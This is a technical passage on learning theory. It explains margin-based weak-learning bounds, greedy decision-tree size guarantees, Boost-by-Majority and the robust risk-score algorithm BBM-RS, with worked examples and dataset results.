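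The proof is easiest when the features are −1 or 1 and the test on a feature predicts that the label equals the feature's value. If a weight in w is negative, we flip the sign of that feature in every example, so we can assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. We draw a graph with the examples on one side and the tests on the other, with a line joining an example to a test if the test classifies it correctly. We then count the lines from both sides.

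1. For one example, y(w·x) is the total weight of the tests that are right about it minus the total weight of those that are wrong. This difference is at least γ, and the two totals sum to 1. The tests that are right therefore have a total weight of at least (1 + γ)/2.
2. The same holds for every example, so it also holds for their average, whatever weight each example carries.
3. Counted from the other side, that average is the average accuracy of the tests, each weighted by w. At least one test must be as good as the average, so its accuracy is at least (1 + γ)/2.

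For example, suppose the label is the majority vote of three features, the value that at least two of them share. With weights of 1/3 each, y(w·x) is 1 when all three features agree and 1/3 when one differs, so the margin is 1/3. The result then guarantees that some feature matches the label at least 2/3 of the time. If all eight possible points are equally likely, each feature differs from the label on only two of them, so it matches 3/4 of the time, which is better than the guarantee. A harder case puts all the probability on three points.

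| Point | Label | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1, 1) | + | wrong | right | right |
| (1, −1, 1) | + | right | wrong | right |
| (1, 1, −1) | + | right | right | wrong |

If the three points carry weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the features are right 50%, 70% and 80% of the time, an average of 2/3. The average is the same for any weights because two features are right about each point, so no weights can put all three features below 2/3. With equal weights, every feature is right exactly 2/3 of the time, so the bound cannot be improved here with tests of this form.

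For features with values between −1 and 1, we can choose the threshold at random from that range. A positive example with the value 0.4 passes the test if the threshold is at most 0.4, which happens 70% of the time. In general, a random threshold on feature i classifies an example correctly with probability (1 + y·xᵢ)/2. If we also choose the feature at random, in proportion to its weight in w, the probability becomes (1 + y(w·x))/2, which is at least (1 + γ)/2. Some fixed feature and threshold must therefore do at least this well on average over the examples. Moshkovitz and colleagues use a finite list of evenly spaced thresholds instead, which lowers their bound by a term α that they can make as small as they like.

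All of these tests predict positive when the feature is at or above the threshold. Once the signs of the features are fixed, the proof needs no tests in the other direction, and the risk-score algorithm later depends on this.

### Weights are a poor guide to the best feature

Even the best test on the feature with the largest weight can be useless. Suppose the first feature is 0.5 for every example, and the second is 0 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. With weights (0.6, 0.4), the weighted sum is 0.3 for positive examples and −0.1 for negative ones, so the data have a margin of 0.1. The first feature has the larger weight, but any test on it gives every example the same answer. The test "second feature at least −0.5" classifies every example correctly.

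A weight of zero doesn't show that a feature is useless either. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a case in which the first feature predicts every label but has zero weight in w, because the other features are enough to achieve the margin. We also can't use w itself as the small model, because it may use every feature, and a tree that reproduces the same rule may be exponentially large. Their method searches directly for the best test. Sorting the examples by each feature makes this fast, because only the thresholds between neighbouring values matter.

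Shalev-Shwartz and Singer had already linked margins to weak tests in *On the Equivalence of Weak Learnability and Linear Separability* (2008). They showed that the two conditions are equivalent when each example is described by the answers of the available tests, and noted that this follows directly from von Neumann's minimax theorem. In the published version of their paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their bound also follows from converting the features to yes/no values and applying this earlier result, and offer the graph argument as a different proof.

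For numerical features, the equivalence does not hold for the original data, and useful tests can exist without a margin. Suppose the data has one feature, which is at least 0.5 for positive examples and above 0 but at most 0.4 for negative ones. A threshold at 0.45 classifies every example correctly, but any weighted sum has the same sign for both classes. Adding a second feature that always equals 1 creates a margin of about 0.034. The result then guarantees an accuracy of only 51.7%, even though the threshold at 0.45 is perfect.

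The assumption is nevertheless restrictive. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (2026) studies how large a set of points can be if, for every labelling and every weighting of the points, some threshold test has a gain of γ. Such a set has at most on the order of (log d)/γ² points, so most labellings of larger datasets must violate the condition.

### Finding the test from a sample

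So far the weights on the examples were known. In practice, the learner sees only a sample and picks the test that does best on it, which may do worse on new examples. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a sample of order

(d + log(1/δ))/γ²

is enough for the chosen test to have an accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ/4 − α on new examples, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guaranteed gain is half of what the best test offers, and the other half allows for sampling error.

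The d in this formula comes from the VC dimension of the tests, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. To see that this dimension is at most d, take any d + 1 points and, for each feature, mark one point with the highest value. This marks at most d points, so at least one is left over. No test can label the leftover point positive and all the others negative, because the point marked for the test's feature passes every threshold that the leftover point passes.

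This bound is far from tight. *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Axis-Parallel Cuts* (2012) shows that the VC dimension of such tests grows like log₂ d. *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (2022) gives the exact value, which is the largest whole number v for which there are at most d ways to choose ⌊v/2⌋ items from v. With 20 features the VC dimension is 6, since there are 20 ways to choose three items from six. With 1,000 features it is only 12. The sample needed to find one good test therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of features, much more slowly than the 2021 formula suggests.

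### From one weak test to an accurate tree

Kearns and Mansour (1996), in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms*, showed that greedy tree learning can reach any desired accuracy by combining tests that are only slightly better than chance, such as tests that are right 55% of the time. They assume that for every weighting of the examples, some available test is right with probability at least 1/2 + g. Data with margin γ meet this condition with g = γ/2. The condition must hold at every node of the tree, where only some of the examples arrive, and it does because the same weights w separate any subset of the data with the same margin.

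Their algorithm starts with a single leaf. At each step it tries every test at every leaf and makes the split that most reduces a total impurity score. At a leaf with 60 positive and 30 negative examples, a test that always answers "positive" is right 2/3 of the time but splits nothing. Kearns and Mansour avoid this problem by applying the assumption to a balanced weighting, in which each class has half of the total weight. The constant test is then right only half the time, so a test that is right more often than that must send different shares of the two classes to each side.

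Suppose a leaf has 60 positive and 30 negative examples, and a test passes 40 of the positive ones and 10 of the negative ones. The test's accuracy on the balanced weighting is 2/3. Splitting on it gives one leaf with 40 positive and 10 negative examples and another with 20 of each. The leaf made 30 errors before the split, and the two new leaves make 10 + 20 = 30, so the split gains nothing if we count only errors. But the Gini score in the form that Kearns and Mansour use, 4q(1 − q) for a leaf with a share q of positive examples, falls from 0.89 to 0.80. Any score that curves downwards in q falls when the new leaves have different shares, and later splits can use that difference to reduce the number of errors.

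How quickly the error falls depends on the curve. Kearns and Mansour compared the rule of CART, the entropy rule of C4.5 (another widely used tree-learning program) and a new rule based on the square root. The table shows how many tests are enough to bring the error below ε; the constant c may differ from row to row.

| Rule | Score of a leaf | Sufficient number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gini (CART) | 4q(1 − q) | 2^(c/(g²ε²)) |
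| Entropy (C4.5) | −q·log q − (1 − q)·log(1 − q) | (1/ε)^(c·log(1/ε)/g²) |
| Square root | 2√(q(1 − q)) | (1/ε)^(32/g²) |

The rules differ most at leaves that are nearly pure. At a leaf with 1% positive examples, the proof guarantees a split that removes about 0.04g² of the leaf's Gini score, compared with 0.25g² of its square-root score. At 0.1% positive, the Gini figure falls to 0.004g², while the square-root figure hardly changes. For the square-root rule, some split therefore always reduces the total score of a tree with t tests by a share of at least g²/(16t). Compounding these reductions shows that the score is at most t^(−g²/32) after t splits. The error is never higher than the score, so the same bound applies to the error and gives the last row of the table.

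From this analysis, Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that on data with a margin, a CART-type algorithm using the square-root rule builds a tree of size (1/ε)^O(1/γ²) with accuracy 1 − ε. For the Gini rule, which CART uses, Kearns and Mansour proved only the much larger bound in the first row. They had no matching lower bound for Gini or entropy, so CART may build smaller trees than its bound guarantees, although they thought the differences between the rules were probably real.

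None of the three bounds contains d, so extra features do not raise the limit on the tree's size. The learner may still need more data to choose among them, because the sample size that Moshkovitz and colleagues give is polynomial in d, log(1/δ) and the tree size.

The constants also make the bound useless for predicting tree size. For the majority of three features, γ is 1/3 and g is 1/6, so the exponent 32/g² is 1,152. For an error of 10%, the bound is 10¹¹⁵² tests. Five tests are enough for a perfect tree, which checks the first two features and then the third only if they disagree. Smaller margins make the exponent even larger, and most margins Moshkovitz and colleagues later measured on real data were far below 1/3.

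### Trees pay for small margins

Part of this dependence on the margin is unavoidable. Kearns and Mansour give the example of a majority vote of n features, where n is odd. With equal weights the margin is 1/n, and any tree with error below 1/4 on uniformly distributed inputs has size exponential in n. A bound without d can therefore still depend on the number of features through γ.

Kearns and Mansour explain why with an argument adapted from Freund's 1995 work on boosting. If the only available test gives the right answer with probability 1/2 + g, independently each time the tree uses it, the best strategy is to repeat the test and take the majority answer. Bringing the error below ε takes on the order of (1/g²)·log(1/ε) repetitions. A tree needs a separate branch for every sequence of answers, so its size is exponential in the number of repetitions, at least (1/ε)^(c/g²) for some constant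 c. The square-root rule reaches this limit apart from the constant, so under the same assumption any other way of building trees can improve only the constant. A majority vote only has to count the answers, so its size is the number of repetitions.

### What earlier analyses of greedy learning assumed

Several other proofs explain the success of methods like CART without assuming a margin, but most of them restrict how the features are distributed. According to *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020), Fiat and Pechyony studied straight boundaries and a class of simple logical formulas when all combinations of yes/no features are equally likely. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach allowed some features to be "yes" more often than others, but still required the features to be independent.

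*Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2020) considers monotone functions, in which raising a feature can never change the label from positive to negative. It proves that if a tree of size s computes such a function, then a close variant of the usual greedy methods finds a tree of size s^O(√(log s)/ε) with error ε, again when all inputs are equally likely. For s = 16 and ε = 0.1, this size is 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, taking the constant in the exponent as 1 and logarithms to base 2. Unlike the margin bound, these bounds relate the size of the learned tree to that of the smallest possible tree, but they are no more practical.

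Some restriction on the function is necessary, because greedy learning can fail to find a small tree even when one exists. *Estimating decision tree learnability with polylogarithmic sample complexity* (2020) repeats an observation by Kearns that for some simple non-monotone functions of d features, a tree of constant size is perfect, yet a greedy method may build one of order 2^d before it does better than guessing. One example is the parity of two of the d features. A tree with three tests computes it, but when all inputs are equally likely, no single feature correlates with the label. No first split gains anything, so the method may split on irrelevant features.

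Moshkovitz and colleagues object that features in real data are rarely independent. In medical records, age is strongly related to many diseases. Their margin assumption allows any relation between features, and they believe theirs is the first proof about CART under an assumption about the data that does not include independence. However, Kearns and Mansour's theorem already held for any distribution, provided that a useful test always exists. The 2021 paper connects that theorem to a margin, which gives a concrete reason why such a test should exist.

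### A small tree that is easy to fool

The bound for greedy trees limits their size and their error on unchanged inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that they are robust, even on data with a large margin.

Suppose the majority-of-three example has a fourth feature that equals 0.01 for positive examples and −0.01 for negative ones. With weights of 1/3 on the voting features and zero on the new one, the margin is still 1/3. Greedy learning splits on the new feature at 0, because that separates the classes perfectly and no voting feature does so alone. The resulting tree has one test and 100% accuracy. But an adversary with a radius of 0.02 can flip its answer on every example, so its robust accuracy at that radius is zero. The tree with five tests on the voting features would stay correct at any radius below 1.

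Moshkovitz and colleagues switched from general trees to risk scores to obtain robustness, because a small change at the root of a tree can swap one subtree for another.

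## 2021: an algorithm with proofs of size, robustness and accuracy

BBM-RS, the algorithm of Moshkovitz and colleagues, learns a risk score in which every test has the form "feature at least θ". It first moves each training example slightly towards the other class. It then adds one test per round using Boost-by-Majority, a boosting method that combines many weak tests into an accurate vote. On data with margin γ, the score uses on the order of log(1/ε)/γ² tests and has robust accuracy of at least 1 − ε at radius γ/2.

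The linear classifier with weights w is also robust when the data have a margin. Changing every feature by at most r changes w·x by at most r, because the absolute weights sum to 1, so the classifier has robust accuracy 1 at every radius below γ. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that standard methods for learning linear models may use too many features to be readable, and that methods which force most weights to zero may not give robust models. BBM-RS guarantees robustness only up to half the radius that w does, but it also guarantees a limit on size that doesn't depend on the number of features.

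### Boost-by-Majority

*Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority* (Freund, 1995) starts from a weak learner, a procedure that finds a rule somewhat better than guessing, however the examples are weighted. By the single-feature theorem, data with margin γ always has a threshold test that is right on at least a fraction p = (1 + γ)/2 of the total weight, so picking the best test gives a weak learner. The user fixes the number of rounds T in advance. Each round reweights the examples and adds the test that does best under the new weights. The final answer is the majority vote of the T tests, with all votes counting equally. We take T to be odd to avoid ties.

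An example's weight is the probability that its next vote will decide the outcome. Beygelzimer, Kale and Luo (2015), in *Optimal and Adaptive Algorithms for Online Boosting*, explain this with a biased coin. Suppose an example has c correct votes when round t begins, and each vote after that round is right with probability p, like a coin landing heads. The example needs (T + 1)/2 correct votes in total. The vote in round t therefore decides the outcome only if exactly k = (T − 1)/2 − c of the T − t later votes are right. The probability of this is

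weight = C(T − t, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(T − t − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The weight is zero if k is negative or larger than T − t. (Beygelzimer and colleagues use half this value, which makes no difference because only the ratios between weights matter.)

Here are the weights for T = 5 and p = 2/3:

| Correct votes so far | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
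|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | – | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | – | – | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Once an example has three correct votes or three wrong ones, later votes can't change the result, so the method gives it no more weight. In the last round, only the examples with two votes on each side have any weight.

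The majority-of-three data show a complete run. We use all eight points and three rounds. The margin is 1/3, so p is 2/3.

1. In round 1, all points have the same weight. Each feature is right on six of the eight, and the learner picks feature 1.
2. In round 2, the two points that feature 1 got wrong weigh 2/3 each, and the other six weigh 1/3 each. Feature 1 is now right on 60% of the weight and the other two features on 80%. The learner picks feature 2.
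3. In round 3, four points have one correct vote and weigh 1 each. The other four already have two correct votes and weigh nothing. Feature 3 is right on all four points that count.

The finished vote is the majority of the three features, which makes no errors.

### How many rounds are enough

The proof tracks each example's failure probability, the chance that it ends with too few correct votes if the coin decides all of its remaining votes. At the start, every example's failure probability is the probability of at most T/2 heads in T flips. After the last round, it is 1 for an example that the vote gets wrong and 0 for one that it gets right, so the average over the examples is the training error. We need to show that this average never rises from one round to the next.

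Suppose an example's failure probability will become a if its next vote is right and b if that vote is wrong. Its current value is then pa + (1 − p)b. A right vote lowers it by (1 − p)(b − a), and a wrong vote raises it by p(b − a). The difference b − a is exactly the example's weight, since it is the probability that this vote decides the outcome. Let W be the total weight of all examples and q the share of it on which the chosen test is right. The sum of the failure probabilities then changes by

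W·[p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q] = W(p − q)

The weak learner guarantees that q is at least p, so the sum cannot rise.

The training error is therefore at most the probability that the coin gives no more than T/2 heads in T flips. Since p exceeds 1/2 by γ/2, Hoeffding's inequality bounds this probability by exp(−Tγ²/2). To bring it down to ε, it is enough to take

T ≥ 2·ln(1/ε)/γ²

This is the bound of order γ⁻²·log(1/ε). With n training examples, an error below 1/n means no errors, so slightly more than 2·ln(n)/γ² rounds are enough for a perfect fit.

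For the majority of three and an error of 10%, the formula gives 42 rounds. Calculating the coin-flip probabilities directly shows that 15 are enough, because the chance of too few heads is then below 10%. Three rounds actually produced a perfect vote, although the proof guarantees only an error of at most 7/27, about 26%, after that many.

The coin also models a simpler way to build a vote when w is known. Each random test from the proof of the single-feature theorem is right about any given example with probability at least p, so a vote of T such tests, drawn independently, is wrong about that example with at most the coin's failure probability. Some particular set of T tests therefore reaches the same bound as Boost-by-Majority. Boosting finds good tests from the data without knowing w.

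In the conference version of his paper, Freund (1990) showed that no general method needs fewer rules than Boost-by-Majority. This result is for the worst weak learner that the assumption allows, so a shorter vote may exist for a particular dataset. The error bound above covers only the training examples. For accuracy on new examples, Moshkovitz and colleagues rely on the existing theory of boosting and state no sample size for the finished score.

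### Why AdaBoost would spoil the score

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, doesn't require the margin in advance. It gives each test its own voting weight, ½·ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the test's accuracy on the weighted examples in its round. On the majority-of-three data, the three chosen tests have accuracies of 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10, so their voting weights are 0.55, 0.80 and 1.10. Any two of these add up to more than the third, so the result is still the majority vote. But a reader would see three different decimals for three features that matter equally. Rounding them to whole numbers can change the model, which is the problem that led Ustun and Rudin to search over whole-number points directly.

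The final model in Moshkovitz and colleagues' algorithm must be a plain sum of tests, and boosting methods other than Boost-by-Majority can meet this requirement. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that it rules out the other methods, including AdaBoost, but *On Communication Complexity of Classification Problems* (2017) describes a version of AdaBoost that ends in an unweighted majority vote. This version also takes on the order of log(1/ε)/α² rounds, where α measures how much better the weak rules are than guessing, so a risk score built with it would have a size limit of the same order.

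Boost-by-Majority's formula for the weights contains p, and therefore the margin, which is a drawback in practice. The tests may not reach p if it is set too high, and the proof then fails, while setting it too low makes the proof require more rounds than necessary. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that the algorithm treats every weak rule equally, even though some do better than others, whereas AdaBoost's ability to adapt is a main reason for its success in practice. Freund (2001), in *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm*, derived BrownBoost from Boost-by-Majority by letting the contribution of each round shrink towards zero. BrownBoost adapts to the rules it receives, but it gives them unequal real-valued weights, so it would spoil the score in the same way as AdaBoost.

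### The steps of BBM-RS

The input is a labelled dataset, the number of rounds T and a shift τ, which is γ/2 in the proof.

1. Subtract τ from every feature of each positive example, and add τ to every feature of each negative one.
2. Compute the Boost-by-Majority weights of the shifted examples.
3. Find the feature i and threshold θ for which the test "xᵢ at least θ" is right on the largest share of the weight. Add this test to the score with one point.
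4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score has T tests.
5. Set the starting value to −T/2, so that the total is positive when more than half of the tests hold.

If the method picks the same test more than once, that test's points add up. This explains the bank marketing score, which starts at −7 and has five tests worth 2, 2, 4, 2 and 4 points. Seven rounds give these points if the test picked in each round adds 1 when it holds and subtracts 1 when it fails, because the total is then −7 plus 2 for every round whose test holds. The method picked the tests on earlier calls and on the employment variation rate twice each, and the other three once each. In the form of step 5, the same score would start at −3.5 and have points of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2, with identical predictions.

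Moshkovitz and colleagues note that the algorithm is fast. For a fixed margin and accuracy, the number of rounds is constant, so the running time is linear in the size of the data, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Why a shifted example protects the original

The robustness proof relies on the fact that an input that passes the test "xᵢ at least θ" still passes it when its features rise. No test subtracts points, so raising features cannot lower the total or change the prediction from positive to negative. Moshkovitz and colleagues call a model with this property monotone. The negative starting value does not affect this because it is the same for every input. Even one test of the form "xᵢ at most θ" with positive points would invalidate the argument, so BBM-RS leaves such tests out.

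Against a monotone model, the adversary's best move on a positive example is to lower every feature by the full radius τ, which reaches the lowest corner of the box around the example. Every other point in the box is at least as high in every feature, so if the model labels the lowest corner positive, it labels the whole box positive. On a negative example, the best move is to raise every feature by τ to reach the highest corner, by the same reasoning.

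Step 1 moves the examples to exactly these corners. So if the score classifies a shifted example correctly, it also classifies every point within τ of the original correctly. The converse holds because the shifted example is in the box. For a monotone model, robust accuracy at radius τ therefore equals ordinary accuracy on the shifted data, and we can measure it exactly with one prediction per example, but for general tree ensembles this requires the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues.

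It remains to show that the shifted data are still learnable. Let x′ be the shifted version of x, and assume that the weights in w are non-negative and sum to 1. Then

y(w·x′) = y(w·x) − τ ≥ γ − τ

With τ = γ/2, the shifted data have margin γ/2. The single-feature theorem applies to them with half the margin, so Boost-by-Majority reaches an accuracy of 1 − ε on the shifted data within

T = 8·ln(1/ε)/γ²

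rounds, rounded up. By the argument about corners, the score has robust accuracy of at least 1 − ε on the original data at radius γ/2. The price of robustness is four times as many rounds as the bound for ordinary accuracy.

The choice of γ/2 is a compromise. Any shift τ below γ leaves some margin, and the number of rounds becomes 2·ln(1/ε)/(γ − τ)². At τ = 0.9γ the remaining margin is a fifth of that at τ = γ/2, so the bound on the number of tests is 25 times as large. At τ = γ there may be no margin left, so the guarantee no longer holds.

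### The majority-of-three score

With γ = 1/3, the shift is 1/6. Positive examples now have feature values of 5/6 and −7/6 instead of 1 and −1, and negative ones have 7/6 and −5/6. The remaining margin is 1/6, so p falls from 2/3 to 7/12. In round 2, the points that feature 1 got wrong now weigh 7/5 as much as the others instead of twice as much. The algorithm still picks each feature once. If it places the thresholds halfway between the neighbouring values, it produces this score, with all values doubled to avoid a fraction:

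| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value (always counts) | −3 |
| Feature 1 at least 0 | 2 |
| Feature 2 at least 0 | 2 |
| Feature 3 at least 0 | 2 |

The point (1, 1, −1) gets a total of −3 + 2 + 2 = 1, so the prediction is positive. The proof guarantees the right answer on all eight points up to a radius of 1/6. The actual limit is 1, because every feature is at a distance of 1 from its threshold and no smaller change alters any test. No classifier could do better, since examples with opposite labels are only 2 apart.

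The difference comes from where the learner places the thresholds. On the shifted data, every threshold between −5/6 and 5/6 gives the same accuracy, and the proof does not require one near the middle. If the learner placed all three at −0.8, the tree would classify the negative example (−1, −1, −1) as positive once all its features rose by 0.2. With thresholds just above −5/6, the radius would be just over 1/6. The guarantee is therefore tight for badly placed thresholds, and a learner that puts them halfway between neighbouring examples can do much better.

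Shifting also handles the feature that misled the greedy tree. That feature was 0.01 for positive examples and −0.01 for negative ones, but after a shift of 1/6 the values are about −0.157 and 0.157. The positive examples now have the lower value, so a test for high values does no better than guessing when the classes have equal weight. BBM-RS therefore selects the voting features, which are still right 75% of the time. In general, the shift reverses the order of two examples on any feature where they differ by less than 2τ.

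The guarantee also holds when a change is measured in ℓ_p distance, for any p ≥ 1. This distance is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the sizes of the changes in each feature, so p = 1 gives the sum of those sizes and p = 2 gives straight-line distance. It is never smaller than the largest single change, which is the ℓ∞ distance. For example, lowering three features by 0.1 each is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ distance, about 0.17 in straight-line distance and 0.3 in ℓ₁ distance. So an input within γ/2 of an example in ℓ_p distance is also inside the box of radius γ/2 around that example, where the score is right.

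The true radius may be larger under these distances, because each additional feature the adversary changes adds to the distance. To flip the label of (1, 1, 1), the adversary must push two features below 0, which takes a change of just over 1 in ℓ∞ distance, 1.41 in straight-line distance and 2 in ℓ₁ distance. To flip the label of (1, 1, −1), it needs to change only one feature, so the radius is 1 under all three distances.

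### Which way each feature points

The proof requires all weights in w to be non-negative, so that a higher value of a feature always counts towards the positive class. Moshkovitz and colleagues ensure this by flipping the signs of features, as in the single-feature theorem. That is harmless in the proof, where w is given, but w is unknown to the algorithm. The pseudocode lists non-negative weights as a property of its input, and no step ensures this. The instructions for Moshkovitz and colleagues' published code describe settings for the dataset, feature scaling, random seed and radius, but none for the direction of a feature.

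A wrong direction can make the algorithm fail on easy data. Suppose the only feature is −0.5 for positive examples and 0.5 for negative ones, with equally many of each. No test of the form "feature at least θ" is right more than half the time, so BBM-RS has no useful test to add to the score, even though one threshold separates the classes. Allowing tests in both directions without changing the shift would not be safe. A shift of 0.05 moves the classes further apart, with the positive examples at −0.55 and the negative ones at 0.55. The test "feature at most −0.52" is perfect on this shifted data but wrong about every original positive example.

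The robustness argument still holds if a direction is wrong. A score made only of "at least" tests is monotone for any data, and its accuracy on the shifted examples still equals its robust accuracy. But this accuracy is no longer guaranteed to be high.

One remedy is to compute w first. For data with a margin, a linear program can find weights that separate the training examples, and their signs give the directions. Another remedy is to give the algorithm a second copy of each feature, multiplied by −1. A positive weight of the same size on the copy can then replace a negative weight on the original feature, without changing the margin.

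The shift must also apply to the copies, and for a positive example it has to lower both the value and its copy. With τ = 0.05, a positive example with the value 0.3 has the copy −0.3, and the shift turns the pair into 0.25 and −0.35. No real input has this pair of values, but every input within 0.05 of the example has a value of at least 0.25 and a copy of at least −0.35, so the monotonicity argument still works. A test such as "copy at least 0.1" means "feature at most −0.1", so the score can use tests in both directions without losing the guarantee. The number of features doubles, but the bound on T doesn't depend on that number.

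In the bank marketing score, the direction of the tests depends partly on how the data were encoded. Moshkovitz and colleagues ran the algorithm on yes/no features, one of which is 1 when the employment variation rate is below −1 and 0 otherwise. The test "employment variation rate below −1" therefore checks whether this feature is high, as the proof requires, even though the rate itself is low. Whoever prepares such a dataset decides which answers BBM-RS can give points for.

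### The origin and the range

The definition of the margin places the boundary at w·x = 0. If the features run from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 experiments, and all weights are non-negative, no negative example can meet the condition. Subtracting a constant from every feature solves this. For example, a single feature that is at least 0.7 for positive examples and at most 0.3 for negative ones has a margin of 0.2 after we subtract 0.5.

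The same step works for any number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and points upwards, and the boundary is at w·x = b. A feature that points downwards can be replaced by one minus its value. Because the weights sum to 1, subtracting b from every feature lowers the weighted sum by b. This moves the boundary to the origin without changing the margin. The step is needed only in the proof. The algorithm doesn't need to know b, because shifting the values and thresholds by the same amount doesn't change any answer.

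The single-feature theorem assumes values between −1 and 1, but the shifted majority-of-three data reach 7/6. Moshkovitz and colleagues apply the theorem to the shifted data without discussing this. We can repair the proof by clipping the shifted values at −1 and 1. Clipping can only raise values that the shift pushed below −1 in positive examples and lower values that it pushed above 1 in negative ones, so it does not reduce the margin. The robustness argument also holds, because an adversary who must keep the features between −1 and 1 still cannot move an example beyond its shifted and clipped version.

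For features that run from 0 to 1, no cutting is necessary. The weighted sum also lies between 0 and 1. It is at least b + γ for positive examples and at most b − γ for negative ones, so b lies between γ and 1 − γ. After we subtract b and shift by less than γ, all values are still between −1 and 1.

### What "small" counts

The 2021 results for trees count internal nodes, while the result for BBM-RS counts the tests in a risk score. These measures can be very far apart. Written as a tree, a score with T different tests has up to 2^T leaves. With the T of the robustness proof, that is

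2^T = (1/ε)^(8·ln 2/γ²) ≈ (1/ε)^(5.5/γ²)

The bound for greedy trees with the square-root rule was (1/ε)^(32/g²), which is (1/ε)^(128/γ²) for g = γ/2. The bound for the BBM-RS score, counted as a tree, has the same form, (1/ε)^O(1/γ²), but with a better constant, and BBM-RS also guarantees robustness. The large saving in size comes from writing the model as a list of points.

Much of the unrolled tree is repetition. After t tests worth one point each, the total is 0, 1, …, or t, and nodes on the same level with the same total have identical subtrees. Merging them leaves t + 1 nodes on that level instead of 2^t, and 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2 internal nodes in the whole diagram. The diagram is no longer a tree, because different paths can lead to the same node. For the majority of three, merging reduces seven internal nodes to six, and leaving out the tests that can no longer affect the answer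 reduces them to four. The smallest tree has five.

The table applies each way of counting to the guarantee for a margin of 1/3 and an error of 10%. The first three rows describe the same robust score, while the bound for greedy trees covers only ordinary accuracy.

| What we count | General formula | Margin 1/3, error 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the score | T = 8·ln(1/ε)/γ² | 166 |
| Nodes after merging equal totals | T(T + 1)/2 | 13,861 |
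| Leaves of the unrolled tree | 2^T | about 10⁵⁰ |
| Bound for greedy trees | (1/ε)^(128/γ²) | 10¹¹⁵² |

Moshkovitz and colleagues count the tests in a model, each a pair of feature and threshold, because they argue that a reader has to take in the whole model. They call this count a global measure and depth a local one. They also argue that comparing models by depth favours trees, because a tree can contain exponentially more of these pairs than a score of the same depth.

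This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to understand or check the model as a whole. The merged diagram supports it, since a reader working through a score has to remember only the running total. The score compares less well with a tree for a single prediction, because a path through a tree skips every test on the other branches, while a score may require all of its tests. Monotonicity helps a little, because once the total is above zero no further test can bring it back down. In the bank score, if the bank has called a client before and the employment variation rate is below −1, the total is already −7 + 4 + 4 = 1, so the prediction is yes regardless of the other three tests.

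The argument also depends on T being small enough for a person to read the whole list of tests. A list of 166 tests is far smaller than a tree with 10⁵⁰ leaves, but few people would add it up by hand. In their experiments, Moshkovitz and colleagues chose T by cross-validation from the multiples of 5 up to 30, rather than calculating it from the margin. They stopped earlier if no test was right on more than 51% of the weight.

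## 2021: tests on thirteen datasets

Moshkovitz and colleagues compared BBM-RS with three other methods on thirteen real datasets. BBM-RS produced the smallest models on nine datasets and had the highest robustness, counting ties, on eleven. Its accuracy was within three percentage points of the best method's on nine datasets. However, six of the eleven robustness results are ties caused by how the data were encoded, and on some datasets BBM-RS was no more accurate, or barely more accurate, than a model that always gives the same answer.

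### The datasets and the four methods

Each dataset is a table of records, and each record belongs to one of two classes. The tasks include predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 (adult), whether a client opens an account after a marketing call (bank), whether a patient has heart disease (heart) and whether an email is spam (spambase). The smallest dataset has 270 patients and the largest has 41,188 calls. Six datasets (adult, bank, careval, compasbin, ficobin and mushroom) contain only yes/no features. In compasbin, for example, a defendant's age is recorded as answers to "below 21?", "below 23?", "below 26?" and "below 46?".

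Moshkovitz and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the rescaled features, which all run from 0 to 1:

- an ordinary decision tree, from a standard software version of CART with the entropy rule;
- RobDT, the robust splitting rule of Chen and colleagues, with a radius of 0.05;
- LCPA, the search for optimal risk scores by Ustun and Rudin;
- BBM-RS with a shift of 0.05.

They trained on a random two-thirds of the examples and tested on the rest, repeated this ten times, and averaged the results. Each method had one setting to tune: the maximum depth of a tree, the maximum number of terms in an LCPA score, or the number of rounds of BBM-RS. They tried 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and kept the value with the best accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a check. They did not consider size or robustness when choosing the value.

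### How separated the data are

Separateness is the largest share of examples that can be kept so that those kept are separated. Moshkovitz and colleagues calculated it for r-separation with the matching method of Yang and colleagues. The exact calculation for linear separation is NP-hard, so they fitted straight boundaries with a linear support vector machine and removed the examples that the best boundary misclassified. A better boundary may exist, so the true linear separateness could be higher than they report.

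The table shows seven of the datasets. The gap is 2r, the smallest distance between opposite classes after the removals for r-separation. The margin is γ after the removals for linear separation.

| Dataset | Features (yes/no) | r-separateness | Gap | Linear separateness | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 36 (36) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| bank | 57 (57) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
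| careval (car ratings) | 15 (15) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.003 |
| diabetes | 8 (0) | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.0008 |
| heart | 20 (13) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.0003 |
| mammo (breast tumours) | 14 (13) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| spambase | 57 (0) | 1.00 | 0.000063 | 0.94 | 0.000002 |

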